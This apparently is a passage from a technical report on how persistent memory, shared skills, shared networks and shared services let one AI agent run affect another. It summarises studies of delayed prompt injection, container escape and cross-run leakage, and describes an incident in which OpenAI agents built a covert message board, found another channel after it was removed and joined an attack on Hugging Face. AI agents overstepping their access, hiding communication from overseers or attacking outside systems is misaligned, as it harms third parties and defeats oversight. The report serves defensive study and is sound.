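A script left in a working folder can also carry one client's convention into another client's run. Suppose one client asks the firm to leave credit notes out of its totals, and the agent writes a script that does so. If the agent reuses the script for the next client, that client's totals will be wrong, and the file may not mention the first client. A fresh sandbox prevents this if the script was only on the old sandbox's disk, but not if the agent also saved it to memory as a successful solution.

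Summaries can also hide where an influence came from. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, ran pairs of online discussions between agents from 200 starting posts. The two discussions in each pair differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. Later agents read a running summary and the message they were answering. The summaries of hostile discussions scored below the usual threshold on a toxicity detector, yet the agents that read them wrote more hostile messages than agents in the constructive discussions did. Removing hostile text before summarising greatly reduced this effect, while cleaning the finished summary could miss it. The study tested hostility, not accounting errors, but filtering before summarising probably matters for those too, because a summary can drop the words that a filter would look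 for and keep their effect.

A summary can also make a claim sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers questioned the agent in another. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

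### Attacks that wait in stored state

The same stores can hold delayed attacks. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* studies such attacks and compares three places where hostile content can be stored: the conversation history, a memory store and a library of skills. Its benchmark has 1,896 cases, including a baseline in which the attack has to succeed within a single request. In the other cases, the agent reads hostile material from a tool during one request, and the user then makes a second, ordinary request. The tools were simulated, and fixed rules checked whether the harmful action had happened.

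The average success rates across seven models were as follows.

| What the attacker plants | Single request | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction for later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to ask the user for missing details first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Skills were the most vulnerable overall, at 45.3%, plausibly because an agent loads a skill as guidance on how to do its work, so an instruction inside one doesn't look out of place. False facts, which don't require the agent to accept a new instruction, worked best in the conversation history. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product, and the agent did so using a product number the attacker had supplied. The user had requested the deletion, so a check on the action alone would have found nothing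 wrong.

When the researchers increased the number of requests between the planting and the trigger to as many as 20, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for false facts planted in the conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% for those planted in skills. A short test would therefore understate the difference between the two.

These figures come from a simulation with models that have since been replaced, and vulnerability varied greatly between models. The first kind of attack on skills succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92.6% of cases and against Llama 3.3 in none. The researchers also ran 150 cases on each of two models in OpenCode, a real coding agent with working file, database and web tools, and the attacks succeeded about 40% of the time.

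Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, measured how long planted content keeps working. They used Nanobot, a small open-source assistant that keeps two files between sessions. One is a memory file, which the control program adds to the model's instructions at the start of every session. The other lists scheduled tasks, and the program wakes the agent every 30 minutes to carry them out, whether or not the user is there. The benchmark has 101 attack tasks in 12 everyday settings such as email, banking and code review. Of these, 30 target the schedule, 36 target the memory file and 35 take effect at once. After each attempt to plant something in a file, the researchers ran five more rounds, each with a fresh agent and no further contact from the attacker.

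The five models differed most in how often they saved the hostile content. GPT-5.4 saved it in 1 of the 30 schedule tasks and Qwen3-235B in 28. Once the content was in the file, most models acted on it most of the time, with little sign of fading. GPT-5.4 acted on 8.3% of the memory attacks in each of the five rounds. Three models' rates on the schedule attacks dropped by three to seven percentage points between the first round and the fifth. Content in a file doesn't fade as it does in a conversation, so each round gave the model practically the same input.

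Stored content almost always took effect, but for the more resistant models this finding is based on very few cases, since GPT-5.4 saved hostile content only four times across both files. The five memory rounds also repeated one request on a topic close to the planted note. A real user's requests would vary more, so Xu and colleagues treat the memory results as an upper limit. That caution doesn't apply to scheduled tasks, which run regardless of what the user asks.

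Xu and colleagues also tested three defences on three of the models. A general instruction to be careful with stored notes reduced the planting of scheduled tasks on GLM-5 from 40% to 3.3% and stopped all planting on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude did worse at its legitimate work. On Qwen, the same instruction raised the planting rate for memory from 66.7% to 83.3%. The second defence told agents they could inspect their files and remove suspicious entries, but no agent removed any. The third labelled the files as untrusted, which reduced planting but hardly affected what the agents did with content already in the files. All three defences are text that competes with other text for the model's attention, so Xu and colleagues recommend controls outside the model, such as blocking suspicious writes or limiting where the agent can send data.

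### Deleting the sandbox leaves the memory

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, each fresh agent worked in the same folder as the last. A new sandbox for every run would have made no difference if the platform had mounted that folder in each one. Starting each run with an empty folder would have removed the hostile entry, but also everything the user had asked the assistant to remember.

Suppose the firm discovers on Thursday that Monday's batch contained a hostile invoice, so it deletes every sandbox the assistant has used and starts again from a clean image. But if Monday's run also saved a false bank account number to the supplier's entry in memory, Friday's run will still read that number and may pay the wrong account.

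*Plant, Persist, Trigger* tests this kind of reset. The researchers took cases in which a model had saved the hostile content but the attack had then failed, and tried another innocent request in a fresh session. For instructions saved to memory by Qwen3.5-Plus, the total success rate rose from 41.0% to 85.6% without any new hostile material. The second figure includes the first, so it could not have fallen, but so large a rise shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that the next session will be safe. For instructions saved as skills, the total rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%.

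Cleaning up therefore requires finding the bad entry and everything derived from it. Agents summarise their memories, merge them and turn successful work into new skills, so one entry can have many descendants. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent repeatedly built new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls this an open problem for shared memory, because a deletion has to reach every copy that any agent derived from the original.

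Restoring the whole memory to Sunday's version would be simpler, since nobody would have to trace individual entries. But the firm would lose every legitimate entry stored since then, and the restore might bring back a record that a client had asked it to erase on Tuesday. To avoid both problems, the platform needs to record which run wrote each entry and which earlier entries that run used. Per-run sandboxes make it easier to record which run wrote an entry, because each sandbox belongs to one known run. When several runs share a sandbox, it may be impossible to tell from a file which run created it.

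### Gumloop's move to one sandbox per conversation

Some material should survive a run, and a platform has to decide what to keep and for whom. Gumloop changed its policy during 2026. In early July, its *Code Sandbox & Secrets* described one persistent sandbox for each user of each agent. A new conversation began with an empty working folder, but packages from earlier conversations were still installed. Files in a separate workspace folder also survived, and members of the same project shared them, so colleagues with separate sandboxes could still leave files for each other. Helper agents worked in the sandbox of the main agent that started them.

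By late November, Gumloop was giving each conversation its own sandbox and restoring that conversation's files if the user returned to it. Two folders carry material between conversations. The personal folder belongs to one user. Everyone with access to the agent can read the team folder, but only members with edit access can write to it. A package installed by the agent now lasts only for the current conversation, unless someone adds it to a list in the team folder. Gumloop installs the listed packages in every new conversation and automatic run.

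Under the July arrangement, a user's bad installation could affect all of their later conversations with the agent, and they might not remember making it. Under the November arrangement, the installation disappears with the conversation, and anything permanent has to go through a folder with a clear audience. But a bad entry in the team's package list now affects every member's conversations, not just one user's. Edit access limits who can make such an entry, but it may not stop an injected command, since Gumloop tells users to ask the agent to update the list, and an agent working for an editor presumably has the editor's rights.

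### Sema4's drafts and Docker's shared skills

Sema4, which sells an agent platform to finance and manufacturing companies, puts a review between a run and the files that later runs will use. According to its *Safe execution and isolation*, each run gets its own virtual machine with a fixed base image and a writable layer on top. The process is as follows:

1. The run starts from a snapshot of the project's files.
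2. The agent works on its own copy.
3. When the run ends, the platform lists every file that the agent added, changed or deleted.
4. The platform stores those changes as a draft.
5. A reviewer accepts all of them, accepts some or rejects them all.

The project's files don't change until someone accepts the draft. The project includes the agent's memories and workflows, so someone must review a new memory just as they would a new spreadsheet, which addresses the main weakness of a fresh sandbox. Two runs at the same time get separate drafts, and if both change the same file, the platform reports a conflict or saves a second copy instead of overwriting the first.

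The gate doesn't cover actions in outside systems, which Sema4 governs separately, so rejecting a draft doesn't recall an email that the agent has sent. Sema4 also lets some agents accept drafts, and a customer who uses that option loses the human check. Even a human reviewer could miss the kind of leftover that Yang and colleagues studied. A script that leaves out credit notes looks sensible to someone who doesn't know that only one client asked for it.

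Docker's product for running coding agents has a store of skills on the user's computer. According to Docker's *Share agent skills*, the store is still experimental, survives the deletion of any sandbox, and is shared by default with new sandboxes that run a supported agent. Docker's *Agent skills* says a sandbox can have read-only access to the store, read-write access, or no access. Read-only is the default, although a diagram in Docker's security overview still labels the connection as read-write. A sandbox keeps its original setting until the user recreates it.

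The read-only setting stops a sandbox from changing the store, but the sandbox still reads what others write there. If any other sandbox has write access, a command injected into that sandbox can change a skill that the read-only one later follows. Docker acknowledges this and says that sharing the store puts all the participating sandboxes "in the same trust boundary". Each still has its own microVM and kernel, but an attacker who uses the store doesn't need to break through either. To recover, the user has to clear the store as well as delete the sandboxes.

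### Read-only input, reviewed output and open folders

These products combine three basic ways to carry files from one run to another.

| Arrangement | What a hostile run can leave for others | What the arrangement depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only input | Nothing, if no run can write to the store | A trustworthy person or process that maintains the contents |
| Reviewed output | Whatever the reviewer accepts | A reviewer with enough time and knowledge to spot a harmful change |
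| Folder that every run can write to | Anything, immediately | A record of who wrote what, so that someone can undo the damage |

Read-only input suits material that changes slowly, such as the firm's tax tables and its approved instructions for credit notes. Reviewed output suits new procedures, if the agent proposes only a few each week. If each of the 1,000 invoices in a nightly batch produced a change to approve, the reviewer would probably start accepting them without reading them. Under all three arrangements, the runs that use the folder can read its contents, so a client's confidential documents shouldn't be stored there.

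Folders that every run can write to are often unplanned. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave groups of four agents a scratch store without telling them that they shared it. Agents found and used each other's results within 20 steps. They don't seem to have been trying to communicate. When its instructions included a clause about rechecking, GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 trials where other agents could see it and all 50 where they could not. It was probably keeping notes for itself that the other agents happened to find. The paper recommends giving each agent its own store unless sharing is intended, and recording who wrote what when it is.

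Separate memory stores don't prevent contamination if agents exchange documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is about contamination that spreads between assistants with private memories through the material they write and read. It could pass between the invoice assistant and the payroll assistant through a weekly report, even if they shared nothing else.

### The case for shared memory

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they can learn from other users' work. If they don't, a platform could turn sharing off. The paper's system, ShareMem, divides memory into experiences and preferences. Experiences describe how to do something, such as how to filter search results on a travel website, and all users' agents can retrieve them. Preferences, such as a user's favourite airline, stay with that user. A shared experience may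 include a step for checking the user's preferred airline, but the agent has to look up the answer in that user's own store.

The main test used recorded web pages and 20 simulated users. For each website, one user had the past demonstrations and another had the new tasks. Across four models, sharing memory between users raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over agents limited to their own user's memory. Gains on two other benchmarks, for personal services and coding, were mostly smaller, at 0.16 to 2.91 points on their main measures.

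Sharing helped less when the user's agent already had relevant experience. With one of the models, Hu and colleagues redistributed the same demonstrations among the users. Sharing added 4.10 points when no user had experience of the website in question and 1.30 points when users had it for about half the tasks. When they had it for nearly all, the difference was −0.13. A bookkeeper's new AI assistant might therefore gain from the firm's shared experience, while one that has handled the same suppliers for a year would probably gain very little.

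The advantage of sharing also depended on the quality of the experience. Human demonstrations gave the best results. When Hu and colleagues replaced them with recordings of agents' own attempts, including the unsuccessful actions, ShareMem's score fell by 5.90 points and the score with private memory fell by 1.53, leaving sharing only about 0.3 points ahead. On a working platform, most of the experience would come from agents. Careful selection recovered some of the benefit. In a separate test that began with no experience and admitted only attempts with at least 90% correct steps, the advantage of sharing was about 2.8 points.

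Hu and colleagues also tried sharing preferences. They labelled each one with its owner's name and instructed agents not to use other people's preferences in place of the user's own, but agents sometimes did so anyway. Among failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences, it wrongly applied one of them in 235 of 6,809 cases on the services benchmark (3.45%) and 166 of 4,904 on the coding benchmark (3.38%). For one model on the coding benchmark, the rate was 10.69%. These counts rely on a model's judgements and include only cases where three repeated judgements agreed. Accepting two out of three would raise the overall rates to 4.02% and 5.53%.

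On both benchmarks, every model also had a higher average score when preferences stayed private. This suggests that the accountancy firm should let its assistants share the method for matching an invoice to an order, but keep each client's payment terms in a store that only that client's runs can read.

But methods are also the hardest material to check. Yang and colleagues found that conventions built into a procedure survived cleaning best. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, skills were the most vulnerable store. Hu and colleagues tested without attackers, so the gains they measured don't account for the harm one hostile contribution could do to everyone who retrieves it.

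ShareMem revises and merges its shared experiences instead of only adding to them, which may make the problem more manageable. On three sets of coding tasks, its shared pools ended with 40, 17 and 1 entries. A version that only added entries ended with 462 to 493 and scored lower on all three. A person could read 40 entries before letting every run use them, and the firm could then give its sandboxes the approved set as read-only input.

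## Sandboxes running at the same time: shared machines, networks and services

A run that starts in an empty sandbox avoids most of what earlier runs left behind, but other runs may be active at the same time. How much they can affect each other depends on what they share. Agenta's two modes are near the extremes. Local runs share one container and everything in it, while cloud runs each get a separate machine from the Daytona service and share nothing by default.

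Local runs share environment variables that include the access token of the runner (the program that starts them) and, if the operator has set one, the key the runner uses to manage the cloud sandboxes. Code in a local run could read that key and presumably interfere with the cloud sandboxes, so a customer who uses both kinds of run may have weaker isolation in the cloud than expected. The container does protect the host computer, whose files stay out of reach unless the operator mounts them.

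A container for each run would stop agents from opening each other's folders, but two runs can share other things too.

| What two runs share | How one could affect the other | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A container | It reads or changes the other's files and settings | A container for each run |
| A kernel | It uses a flaw in the kernel to leave its container | gVisor or a microVM |
| A network | It connects directly to a program in the other's sandbox | A network for each run, or none |
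| A writable service | It leaves data that the other reads, or changes data that the other needs | Separate accounts and storage, or read-only access |

### Activepieces and one flow per worker

Activepieces, a tool for building automated workflows ("flows"), combines two measures. The operator chooses a sandbox for flow code, based either on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, or on kernel namespaces, the Linux feature behind containers. In the recommended set-up, each worker, the program that executes flows, also runs only one flow at a time. If a flow's code escaped its sandbox, it would still be in a container where no other flow was running. The drawback is that a worker can't start a second flow until the first has finished.

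This guarantee covers code, memory and files while a flow executes, but not the database where Activepieces keeps its tenants' records. The application has to limit every database query to the right project or platform. If a programmer forgot that limit in one query, a flow could receive another tenant's records even if its sandbox worked perfectly. Activepieces also warns that a weaker sandbox setting narrows the guarantee. Running one flow at a time prevents overlap, but doesn't by itself delete the previous flow's files.

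### Shared kernels, gVisor and microVMs

*Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running agents in microVMs, points out that the shared kernel is the weak point of containers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited kernel flaws, excessive privileges and configuration mistakes in containers. The benchmark's designers had planted these weaknesses, so the result doesn't give an escape rate for well-configured containers, but it does mean that an operator can't count on an agent to overlook a mistake.

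An attacker who took over gVisor's substitute kernel could then attack the real one, though through a much smaller set of calls. gVisor is easier to deploy than a microVM because it doesn't need a processor with virtualisation features, according to the documentation for Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, the widely used system for managing containers.

gVisor does slow some work down. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of agents in healthcare, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds to open a network connection and 20% to 40% more time for reading files in sequence. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer each request, so users of that system would hardly have noticed. A run that searches thousands of documents might.

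*SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs, treats a microVM as a stronger boundary than a container, but is more cautious about other comparisons. Apple's built-in sandbox, for example, shares the computer's kernel but enforces detailed rules inside it, so whether it is safer than a microVM depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Safety also depends on how well a sandbox is implemented.

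Red Hat, a software company, sells a version of Agent Sandbox and warns that it isn't a hardened boundary unless the operator also turns on Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine. In Red Hat's July 2026 demonstration, malicious code produced through prompt injection escaped from an ordinary container and reached the surrounding system's secrets, but the same code stayed inside the Kata virtual machine. Red Hat sells the stronger product and chose the attack, so the demonstration illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how often either boundary fails.

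Even separate virtual machines usually share a processor, whose speed changes with its workload. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) trained a neural network to recognise software from these changes, and the method worked against both gVisor and Firecracker, the microVM software that AWS uses. An attacker might learn this way that someone on the same machine was running a payroll program, but not the salaries it processed. Researchers also keep finding flaws in sandbox products. In October, Smalley (2026) reported one in a widely used product in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*.

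A microVM seems the best default of the three for runs from different tenants, because an escape would expose another company's data. A container may be enough between two runs of the same bookkeeper. But none of these boundaries helps if the platform lets the sandboxes connect to each other.

### Tencent's audit of evaluation software

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) audits such connections in software that evaluates agents. Zhuque Lab, a security group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published it in September 2026. An evaluation gives many agents separate tasks at the same time, and its designers have good reason to keep the agents apart, because the scores mean little if agents can pass answers to each other.

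The audit covered 14 deployments across 15 public code repositories, with agents that write code, use browsers, operate phones or work with business software. The researchers traced the default settings and the published launch instructions, kept copies of 70 source and documentation files, and ran five probes on their own machines.

One probe used mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source coding agent that starts a separate Docker container for each task. It doesn't give each container its own network, so Docker connects them all to its default one. The researchers generated three unique pieces of text, put each one in a container, and read it from another container over the network. All three arrived unchanged. An attempt to read before anything had been sent failed, and the receiving container had no copy of the file, so the text must have come across the network. When the researchers turned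 off the receiver's network, the read failed, but the container could still run commands.

Harbor, another tool for running evaluations, also uses Docker containers but creates a network for each session. In Harbor, the sender could read its own marker, but the receiver's attempt to read it timed out. An operator who knew only that both tools use "separate containers" would not know that their network isolation differs.

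| Deployment | Arrangement | What the audit found | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Separate containers, one default network | Three markers passed between containers | Probe |
| Harbor | Separate containers and networks | The direct read failed | Probe |
| Inspect | Networking turned off in the generated Docker settings | No direct network path | Source code |
| SWE-bench Pro scoring | One workspace for several attempts at a task | One attempt could overwrite another's files | Probe |
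| WebArena | Shared websites and accounts | One run could leave data for another | Source code |
| tau-bench retail | Fresh data for each trial | Two trials had independent data | Probe |

In SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the problem arises after the agents have finished. The scoring program gives each attempt's result file its own name but reuses one workspace for attempts with the same task and output folder. In the probe, one attempt overwrote another's files in that workspace. This can happen without any agent misbehaving, and the program could assign a score to the wrong attempt.

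In WebArena, agents do tasks on simulated websites. Each agent has its own browser, but they all use the same sites with shared accounts, so a change that one agent makes can be visible to the next. The software lowers this risk by scheduling tasks that depend on each other and by not running repeated trials in parallel. Even if two runs never overlap, an object saved in the first can still affect the second. The retail part of tau-bench, which simulates a shop's customer service, avoids this by reloading its data for each trial.

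These arrangements can differ between projects that run the same benchmark. Scale AI's customised agent for SWE-bench Pro works in cloud sandboxes, while the OpenHands project runs its agents for the same benchmark in Docker workspaces.

The audit shows which paths were available, not how often agents use them. Wu and colleagues told the receiver where to find the sender and used no AI model in the probes, whereas an agent on a real task would have to discover the path and have a reason to use it. They also chose the deployments instead of sampling them at random, and they didn't test the cloud sandboxes.

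Turning the network off, as Inspect does, is simplest when the control program is outside the sandbox. If the whole agent is inside, it needs a connection to the model. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents with memory, kept Docker's default network for that reason. It claims only that the answers and scoring files are absent from the agent's container, and expressly doesn't claim network isolation. One score was near 0.73 before the files were isolated and 0.59 in an early table afterwards. The paper treats both figures as superseded, and chance may explain part of the gap. An operator who runs the whole agent inside the sandbox could allow only the connection to the model.

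### How agents respond to another run's work

A path between runs matters more if the receiving agent acts on what arrives. Wu and colleagues tested this separately with 20 simulated tasks in areas such as accounts payable, medical email and software releases. Each task offered the agent one forbidden action and one safe way to finish.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agent received a legitimate task. In the second, it received a direct request for the forbidden action. In the third, it inherited an unfinished work history in which a model with weakened safeguards had accepted the harmful request and was about to carry it out, and the only new instruction was "Continue". The figures show how often each model went on to take the forbidden action.

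| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Three of the models were much more likely to carry out a harmful plan when it was presented as work in progress than as a request. When the researchers cut some of the histories short, GLM-5.3-Flash took the forbidden action in 6 of the 22 cases where the history ended in a complete command, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in the middle of a thought or sentence. A complete command may therefore be more dangerous for one run to pass to another than a half-written plan.

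Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so small differences mean little. The researchers also presented the history as the agent's own earlier work. A note from a stranger on a shared server would probably influence an agent less, and no agent in this test had to find one.

### The message board at OpenAI

A service that several runs can write to connects them even if they have no direct network path. Developers sometimes connect agents this way on purpose. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, put three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and joined them through a chat server. The sandboxes limit what each agent can do to the machine but don't restrict the messages the agents send each other.

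At OpenAI, agents created such a channel without permission. The company trained and tested models in containers, one for each run, and intended most agents to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some runs had no internet access but could use an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents logged in with shared credentials and could write to the service as well as read from it.

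In May 2026 an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents built this message board with the access they already had, without exploiting a flaw. Such communication often began when an agent saved a note for itself and another agent found it, much as in the experiment with the scratch store that agents didn't know they shared.

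In early July OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credentials from new runs and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt service.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what followed. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with separate tasks. About 1,200 of them used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack did exploit software flaws, and the agents used the board to share discoveries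 and divide the work.

Many of the agents that sought help had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The board also changed what agents tried to do. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of 533 agents active on it while the attack was growing soon joined the attack.

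Every run had its own container throughout, which kept the agents' files apart, but all the agents could write to one service and read what the others had written. A narrower sandbox scope would only have connected more sandboxes to that service, and the agents could still have used the board if each run had been in a microVM. Read-only access to the packages or a separate copy of the service for each run would have closed this route, provided the restriction held. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that the service was both the channel between the sandboxes and the agents' way out to the internet.

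A shared board can also spread a bad idea much further than a link between two runs. Wu and colleagues describe this with a formula from the study of epidemics:

`R₀ = d × q`

Here *d* is the average number of other runs that a misbehaving run reaches before it stops, and *q* is the share of those runs that adopt its behaviour. If a run reaches ten others and a fifth of them adopt its behaviour, *R₀* is 2, so each misbehaving run produces two more on average and the behaviour can spread. If the platform limits each run to reaching three others, *R₀* falls to 0.6 and the behaviour tends to die out. Training models to distrust messages from other runs lowers *q*. Separate networks and services lower *d*, which is very large when all runs can read a shared board. The formula assumes that all runs are alike, and nobody has estimated its values for the OpenAI incident.

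The account of May comes only from OpenAI, because the outside investigation mainly covered July 7 to 13. The investigators took no payment and analysed more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the cases they marked. Both OpenAI and the investigators reported that agents in separate sandboxes communicated through the package service. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for these tests, and the main model was an unusually persistent research prototype, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents on a customer platform would behave this way.

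OpenAI has since required virtual machines for high-risk code and added two independent layers of network control. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, which is the change that most directly addresses the message board.

A platform has fewer options if the writable service belongs to someone else. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had also used a public wiki as a message board. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the wiki's history that found about 18,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems. OpenAI could not give each run its own copy of a public website, so it could only restrict which sites its runs could write to. The accountancy firm would face the same limit with a supplier's online portal that all its invoice runs update.

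### Testing isolation with a marker

An operator can check for these paths with the method that the Tencent researchers used on mini-SWE-agent. Suppose the accountancy firm wants to know whether one invoice run can read another's data. With test accounts and no real client files, it could proceed as follows:

1. Generate a random marker that has never existed before.
2. Search for it from run B, and confirm that it is absent.
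3. Plant it in run A, for example in a file, an environment variable or a record in the accounting system.
4. Read it from run A, to confirm that it is there.
5. Search for it from run B.
6. Search in the same way from run C, which deliberately shares the relevant folder, network or account with run A. This search should succeed.

A broken test looks like perfect isolation unless it includes a control that should succeed. In Harbor, the receiver's attempt would also have timed out if the program offering the marker had never started. The sender ruled that out by successfully reading its own marker. Run C also tests the search. If C can't find a marker that it should see, B's failure to find it isn't evidence of isolation.

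The firm should repeat the test with B starting after A has finished, since some stores outlast both sandboxes. It should also test whether B can change A's data. B can try to overwrite a marker that belongs to A, and A can then check whether the text has changed. A test for leaked text alone would have missed the overwritten files in SWE-bench Pro.

A script is better than an agent for these searches because an agent might not look in the right place, so its failure to find a path would be weak evidence that none exists. A separate test is needed to find out whether agents discover an open path during ordinary work.

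Ready-made tests can do part of the checking. SandboxEval tests an environment for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative security study, counts 51 properties in SandboxEval. But a general test won't include the firm's own accounting system or shared mailbox, so the firm would have to plant markers there itself.

### What a 92% defence rate measured

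Published isolation scores also need to be read in light of what was tested. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) simulated a company whose human resources, finance and research departments each had a separate model and document store. It reports a 92% defence rate over 55 infrastructure-level attempts.

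Of the 55, 35 were attacks on the passwords and other credentials for the departments' databases, and 2 of these succeeded. The other 20 were log entries, 2 of which exposed information they should not have. The defence rates were therefore about 94% and 90%, which average roughly 92%. Pooling all 55 gives 51 successful defences, or 92.7%.

None of these attempts tested whether code could get from one sandbox to another. A database password and a log entry also leak for different reasons, so a single percentage for both is hard to interpret. Shared logs can leak even where each department has its own model. That finding is more useful to a platform than the percentage, because logging is one of the services that operators most often centralise.

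Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts that asked one department's model for another department's secrets, and report that none succeeded. This result is hard to assess because they don't say how many prompts they tried. Their total of 127 tests includes only the 55 attempts and 72 tests of whether data disappeared after a session.

### How much zero leaks can prove

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of revealing a leak, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

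`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. This is the upper limit with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a leak | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
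| 55 | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Wu and colleagues give the figure for 20 trials as a warning about their own test, in which three of the four models took no forbidden action on 20 legitimate tasks. Even if the accountancy firm ran 300 trials without a leak, the true leak rate could still be almost 1%. If that rate applied to each of the 1,000 invoices in the nightly batch, about ten could leak each night.

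An observed leak is much stronger evidence because, with the right controls, a single marker that crosses proves that a path exists. This is why three were more than enough for mini-SWE-agent.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue of isolation tests. For example, 300 reads between the same two containers mostly repeat one test, because the containers either share a network or they don't. The firm would learn more by varying the machines, the timing, the load and the order in which sandboxes start. It should also read the configuration. In Harbor's case, the code that creates a network for each session is stronger evidence of separation than the one read that timed out.

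The assumptions do not hold against an adaptive attacker. The trials estimate how often the tested methods work, but an attacker can study the system, drop whatever fails and look for an untested method. If one exists, it may succeed every time, however many clean trials came before. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they lost their first message board. On the day the agents opened another route, a marker test of the one OpenAI had closed could have come back clean.

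Repeated attempts would also defeat a defence even if its failure rate really were fixed and small. Even 3,000 clean trials can't establish a failure rate below 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 independent attempts would expect about ten successes and would almost certainly get at least one. Marker tests are better at catching accidents, such as an update that puts every container back on one network, and an operator can run them automatically after each change.

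## Credentials and the authority they carry

Like two runs that log in to the same mailbox, runs in separate sandboxes can change each other's data if they have a key to the same outside system. Suppose the accountancy firm keeps the books of its 40 client companies in one online accounting service. It gives every run a fresh microVM and a copy of the firm's key to that service. A run that handles one client's invoices can then open any client's ledger. The reasoning has four steps:

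1. A sandbox limits what code can reach from the place where it runs, such as files, processes and network addresses.
2. A credential lets whoever presents it act in a system somewhere else.
3. That system decides what to allow by checking the credential. It usually has no way to tell which sandbox a request came from, or which client the run was working for.
4. If every sandbox holds a key that is valid for all 40 clients, every run can therefore reach all 40, however new or well isolated its sandbox is.

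This conclusion no longer holds if the firm gives each run a key with narrower permissions, or has something other than the agent check each request against the run's task. Reducing the sandbox scope does not narrow the key's permissions or add that check.

### The scope of the sandbox, the secret and the permission

| What has a scope | What the scope determines | A wide setting | A narrow setting |
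|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Which work shares files and processes | One microVM for all the firm's runs | One microVM per run |
| Secret | Which runs can use the key, and for how long | A permanent key in every sandbox | A token for one run that expires after an hour |
| Permission | What the accounting service lets the key's holder do | Read and change all 40 ledgers | Read one client's unpaid invoices |

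A credential can be narrow in one respect and wide in others. If a token expires after an hour but opens all 40 ledgers, a prompt-injected agent still has enough time to read them all.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much the permission matters when the secret is already narrow. The main experiment had 128 hand-written tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each, the agent read material containing a hostile instruction, such as to delete the file it was supposed to summarise. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted it to four versions of the service, so the model's randomness could not explain any difference between them.

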